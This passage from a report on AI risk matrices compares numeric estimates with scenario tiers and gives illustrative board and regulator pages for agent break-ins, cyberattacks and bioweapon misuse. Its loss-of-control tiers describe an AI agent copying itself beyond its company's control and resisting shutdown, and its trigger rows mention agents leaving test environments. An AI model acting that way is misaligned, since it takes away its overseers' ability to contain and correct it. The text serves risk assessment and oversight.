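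The evidence for the proposal is theoretical. In a mathematical model, Carpenter and colleagues find that the process gives better estimates than relying only on past events. Most safety teams already consider some events without precedent, so this is a weak comparison. Still, a team of scenario writers might have described events like the 2026 break-ins during testing in advance. A small company could try the idea cheaply by asking two outsiders to write five scenarios and its insurer to price them.

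### When to use numbers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports advice from experts at a meeting convened by Oxford University's AI governance institute. They advised companies to estimate likelihood and severity in numbers where they can, to define risk tiers by scenarios where they can't, and to define tiers by what the model can do only if scenarios also fail. Most developers' frameworks start with the last of these options.

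Cyberattacks are the memo's main example of a risk suited to quantitative estimates. The field has mature methods, and attackers will probably use AI on weak targets before strong ones, so small losses should give warning of large ones. The memo's case also relies on existing systems for reporting incidents. That reliance looks less convincing after 2026, when the European Commission learned of some AI incidents from the press.

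In a scenario-based system, the top tier is the complete disaster and the lower tiers are partial versions of it. For loss of control, the top tier might be "an AI agent copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down". A lower tier might be "an agent copies itself but the company shuts it down within a day", and the lowest "an agent tries to copy itself and fails". Observers can tell which of these has happened without agreeing on a probability.

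Caputo and colleagues would switch from numbers to scenarios when the error bars become "unacceptably large", but don't say how large that is. The threshold should depend on the decision. The interval for hazard C's likelihood, 0.01–2%, spans a factor of 200. But the $200 million safeguard discussed earlier, which halves that likelihood, pays for itself at anything above 0.02%, so it is worth buying across nearly the whole interval. A much narrower interval would not settle the decision if the break-even likelihood fell in the middle of it.

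The memo also recommends a safety buffer that grows with measurement error and the seriousness of the tier. Wisakanto, Murray and two of Murray's co-authors also helped write the memo, so its support for numbers isn't independent of the methods described above.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The most common objection is that putting a number on an unprecedented event is false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate money, as a board wants to do. A director may also remember hazard C's 0.3% and forget the interval. Carpenter and colleagues raise the deeper problem that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can list the possible events.

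The main reply is that choosing a band requires the same guesses but makes them harder to see. An assessor who puts hazard C in the 0.2–1% band has judged that its probability is above 0.2%, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for a point estimate of 0.3%. The word "unlikely" obscures the guess even more, because two experts who both choose it may differ by a factor of ten without finding out, whereas Murray and colleagues argue that published numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree.

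Some supporters of quantified risk accept part of the objection. Wisakanto and colleagues use tenfold likelihood bands because they consider exact probabilities falsely precise for events without precedent. A wide band is a fair way to present a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten, but it works less well when the guess is near a boundary or needs to be added to other risks.

The dispute is partly about what readers remember, and the flood-risk trials didn't test intervals. The objection is still a good reason never to print "0.3%" without a range, but it does little to justify using words instead, since they are just as uncertain and harder to check. The objection is strongest for events that nobody has described. Those events should have no number, and the page should list the kinds of harm the team hasn't assessed.

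### A page for the board

The first layout is for directors deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to fund. All the entries are illustrative. Its heading would read, "These estimates cover the next twelve months worldwide and include any developer's models, including during testing and internal use. They assume current safeguards are in place and show total risk, not the increase over a baseline. Ranges are 90% intervals."

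| | A: AI agent breaks into another company's systems | B: AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure | C: AI-assisted biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, out of 1,000 | 300 (200–450) | 40 (5–150) | 3 (0.1–20) |
| Society's loss if it happens | $20 million ($5–80 million) | $3 billion ($300 million to $21 billion) | $2 trillion ($50 billion to $10 trillion), from 150,000 deaths |
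| Company's loss if it has to pay | $20 million | $3 billion | $30 billion (everything it has) |
| Society's expected loss | $6 million ($1–25 million) | $120 million ($5 million to $1 billion) | $6 billion ($20 million to $40 billion) |
| Evidence for the likelihood | Adapted | Adapted | Judged |
| Colour and action | Yellow: head of safety approves in writing | Red: no release without a board vote | Red: no release without a board vote |
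| Rate again if | An agent leaves a test environment | Testers take over the simulated grid in half of their attempts | Someone publishes a reliable way around the model's refusals |

Below this, the page would give the three probabilities from the exceedance curve and a plain table of safeguards:

| Safeguard, each of which halves one likelihood | Cost per year | Society saves | Company saves |
|---|---|---|---|
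| A: shared standard for isolating agents during tests | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| B: better defences at power companies | $30 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| C: screening of orders at companies that make DNA | $200 million | $3 billion | $45 million |

Directors most need to discuss the last row. The safeguard against C saves society fifteen times its cost, but shareholders get back less than a quarter of what they pay. A matrix with one severity axis can't show that conflict.

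### A page for the regulator

A regulator needs less about the company's budget and more about how the team reached its estimates. The European Code accepts several formats, so a company could attach this page to whichever one it files. The heading and the intervals would be the same as on the board's page, and the entries are again illustrative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood without safeguards | 60% | 15% | 1.5% |
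| Likelihood with safeguards | 30% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Part due to this company's model | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
| Worldwide loss | $20 million | $3 billion | $2 trillion |
| Part of the loss in the regulator's country | $1 million | $150 million | $40 billion |
| Severe version, rated separately | 1%, $200 million | 0.4%, $21 billion | 0.03%, $10 trillion |
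| Assumption that matters most | Test networks have no route to the internet | Real power grids are harder to attack than the simulated one | The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests |
| Who checked it | Outside security firm | Outside testers, without access to the grid simulation | Nobody outside the company |

Under the table, the company would give the model version and the date of each test, list safeguards that protect against more than one hazard, and repeat the events that would require a new rating. It would also list what it left out, such as slow damage to public trust.

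The bottom two rows show that Hazard C has the largest loss and that its rating depends on a safeguard no outsider has tested. A regulator with time for only one inspection could use it on Hazard C.

### A checklist for someone else's matrix

A reader can answer the first six questions from the page itself. The others are for the people who made it.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What period, models and safeguards do the ratings cover? | The heading doesn't say, or hazards differ |
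| Could anyone tell a year later whether each event had happened? | Rows such as "misuse" or "loss of control" |
| Do the bands on both axes have numerical limits? | "Unlikely" and "major" with no figures |
| Whose losses does severity measure? | The company's losses only, in a decision about public safety |
| How bad could a hazard in the top severity band be? | No estimate beside an open top band |
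| Does every red hazard have a larger expected loss than every green one? | Scores from multiplying band numbers |
| What are the estimate and interval behind each mark? | The team recorded only the band |
| What did the team count? | Nobody can name a set of events or a test |
| What is the combined risk, and which hazards share a safeguard? | Many green cells and no total |
| Which model did the team test, and when? | The company has since released a more capable one |
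| Who checked the ratings? | Only the team that built the model |
| What did the team leave out? | "Nothing" |

If the matrix is missing its time period or the limits of its bands, the reader should send it back before discussing any colours, because two people could agree on a cell and mean different things. Most other gaps take one conversation to fill. If the team can't give an estimate for its worst hazard even in conversation, the board should treat that rating as unknown, whatever its colour.
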